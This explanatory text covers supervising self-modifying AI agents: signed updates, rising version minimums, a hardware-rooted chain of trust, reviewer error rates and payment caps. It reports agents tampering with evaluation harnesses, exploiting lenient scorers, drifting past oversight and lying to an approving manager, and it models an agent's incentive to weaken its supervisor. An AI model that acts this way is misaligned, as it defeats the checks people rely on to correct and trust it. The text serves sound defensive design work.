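Digital signatures let the supervisor verify approvals. After a version passes review, the update gate computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The supervisor has the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. Before every start, the supervisor computes the fingerprint of the files on disk and compares it with the signed one. If anyone has changed the files since the review, the fingerprints differ and the supervisor doesn't start that version. This check works only if the agent can't access the private key or make the gate sign an unreviewed version.

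The signature should cover everything the company reviewed, including prompts and settings. Zhu and Wang identify each version by eight items, among them its code, choice of model, memory policy and enforcement settings.

A signature alone doesn't prevent someone from reinstalling an old version with a known fault, because its signature remains valid. The supervisor therefore also needs a minimum version number that can only rise. Suppose version 3 of the invoice agent sometimes attaches an approval to the wrong bill, and version 4 fixes this. Once version 4 has passed its trial, the company raises the minimum to 4:

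| Version on disk | Signature | Compared with the minimum | Supervisor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | Valid | Below | Refuse |
| Version 4 | Valid | Equal | Start |
| Version 5, as reviewed | Valid | Above | Start |
| Version 5, changed since review | Invalid | Above | Refuse |

If version 5 fails its trial, the supervisor can still return to version 4, provided it has not already raised the minimum version to 5. If it raised the minimum before the trial ended, a failure would leave the supervisor with nothing to run.

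Under Zhu and Wang's rollback rule, restored code counts as a new version and needs a new number and a new approval. This is stricter and takes longer than the rule in Ouroboros, which lets a previously reviewed version return without another review. A company that adopts the stricter rule should have a fallback version approved in advance.

The minimum has to be stored where restoring a backup can't lower it, for example in a hardware counter that can only increase. The supervisor should also fetch updates itself, so that an urgent repair doesn't depend on the agent to deliver it.

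### Who may update the supervisor

The supervisor needs repairs too. The agent can report a fault in the supervisor or suggest a fix, but it must not be able to approve or install one. People should approve these fixes with a different key from the one used for agent updates, so that a mistake at the agent's update gate can't cause the supervisor to be replaced.

Whatever checks the supervisor's code also needs protection, which leads to a chain:

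| Component | Who approves a change | What verifies it at startup |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reviewers at the update gate | Supervisor |
| Supervisor | Engineers with a separate key | Operating system |
| Operating system | The company's administrators | Firmware, the machine's built-in startup software |
| Firmware | The manufacturer and the machine's owner | A key in hardware that software can't rewrite |

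Any program added to supervise the supervisor would itself need supervising, so the chain has to end in hardware that no program can change or in people who control the machine. Even with hardware checks, people decide which keys to trust, and someone has to be able to cut the power.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a similar division. The agent may propose changes to its own prompts, tools, skills and memory, but it can't write to a kernel that contains the scoring programs, the update gate and the budget limits. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel. If a proposed change improves the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gate holds it for a person to review. The human operator fixed bugs in the kernel, so a person kept authority over it.

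Ouroboros separates its launcher from the editable repository for the same reason. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) also keeps the program that checks mathematical proofs and determines rewards outside the part that agents can rewrite.

### Whether agents have a reason to weaken their supervisors

The argument that an agent with almost any goal will avoid shutdown also implies that the agent would have a reason to weaken a supervisor that can shut it down. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises a broader version, in which agents with very different final goals would also try to preserve their current goals and acquire resources. A supervisor can replace an agent with a version that has other goals, and it can restrict the agent's resources, so the agent would have further reasons to weaken it.

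A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Let *V* be the value to the agent of finishing its work, and let *p* be the probability that the supervisor would otherwise stop it. An attempt to weaken the supervisor costs the agent *c* and succeeds with probability *s*. The attempt is worthwhile for an agent that cares only about finishing if

*spV* > *c*.

If *V* is 100 points and *p* is 5%, an attempt that is certain to succeed is worth 5 points. If the supervisor is out of the agent's reach, *s* is close to zero, and even a small downside makes the attempt a bad choice. So separating the supervisor from this agent reduces the agent's incentive to try as well as its chance of success.

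The main reply is that *V* depends on the agent's goals and training. If the invoice agent valued only authorised payments, it would gain nothing by making unauthorised ones. Everitt and colleagues present the view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. This view allows for such an agent, but it also implies that good goals won't appear automatically as systems become more capable. Corrigibility proposals such as Holtman's are attempts to design suitable goals, but they assume a known reward function, which a language model may not have.

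The argument also has exceptions. An agent might benefit from changing its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. By the same reasoning, an agent that can get work only while people supervise it has a reason not to interfere with the supervisor. Eric Drexler argues that a very capable AI system doesn't have to be an agent that plans towards a goal. Critics worry that developers will have strong incentives to build such agents anyway, since they are more useful.

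*Layered Mutability* (2026) argues that gradual drift describes the risk better than sudden hostility does. Self-modifying agents would change in "ordinary, locally defensible ways" faster than people could keep track. In a preliminary experiment, undoing a visible change didn't restore the agent's original behaviour. The invoice agent might shorten its approval procedure slightly in each of ten updates, each time for a sensible reason, until the manager no longer checked anything important.

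*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) provides some evidence of interference. A model used to audit five self-improving systems flagged edits that undermined evaluation, records or other safeguards in 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations, although nobody has verified those labels.

A company doesn't have to settle this debate before separating the supervisor from the agent, because separation protects against drift and manipulation as well as deliberate resistance. The debate matters more for safeguards that rely on cooperation, such as the Self-Healing Harness, whose gate is designed for an agent that isn't trying to evade it.

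### Reviewers who can be misled

An agent that can't write to the update gate still writes the changes that the gate's reviewers read. To measure how well models review such changes, Wang, Zhang and Shao planted harmful edits and matching harmless ones in real updates. The model that was best at finding the harmful edits, GPT 5.6 Sol, located 86.7% of them and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones.

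Suppose a company reviews 1,000 edits, of which 20 are harmful. At those rates, the model would find about 17 of the harmful edits and miss three. It would also flag about 91 harmless edits, so only about one flagged edit in six would be harmful. A person reviewing more than 100 flagged edits may start to approve them without much thought. The miss rate could be higher if an agent's edits depended on what the reviewer tends to notice.

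Protecting a scoring program doesn't make it correct either. In Ganesan's project, agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round. In one fully automated run, an agent wrote a score that pointed in the wrong direction. The system tested scoring programs on known cases, had another agent look for flaws, and checked the final result independently, but none of these checks caught the error.

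Reviewers are harder to mislead if they have evidence that the agent didn't write. For the invoice agent, that evidence could include the gateway's payment log and the results of tests that the gate ran. The agent's explanation of a change can help a reviewer decide where to look, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the change is safe.

### Harm within permitted actions

A $240 payment for a fraudulent bill complies with the $500 rule, so the gateway allows it. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a security monitor for agents, explains that whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse must therefore block some legitimate work or let some harmful actions through.

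The company can limit the loss without identifying every bad payment. If the gateway caps unapproved payments at $2,000 a day and the accounts department compares them with orders every five days, the agent can misdirect at most $10,000 between checks. A lower cap or more frequent checks would reduce that amount, but would also cause more delays or give the accounts department more work.

Delaying some actions also helps. *Kairos* distinguishes effects on outside parties, which are irreversible once sent, from changes that a system can hold and later discard. The gateway could hold the first payment to any new supplier for a day while someone confirms that the supplier exists.

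Ordinary messages are harder to restrict, because the agent has to communicate with people to do its job. It could falsely tell the manager that an $1,800 bill matches an order, and the manager might approve the payment. The gateway would then send the money, because the approval was genuine. To make that less likely, the approval request should show the manager the original bill and order, taken directly from the company's records.
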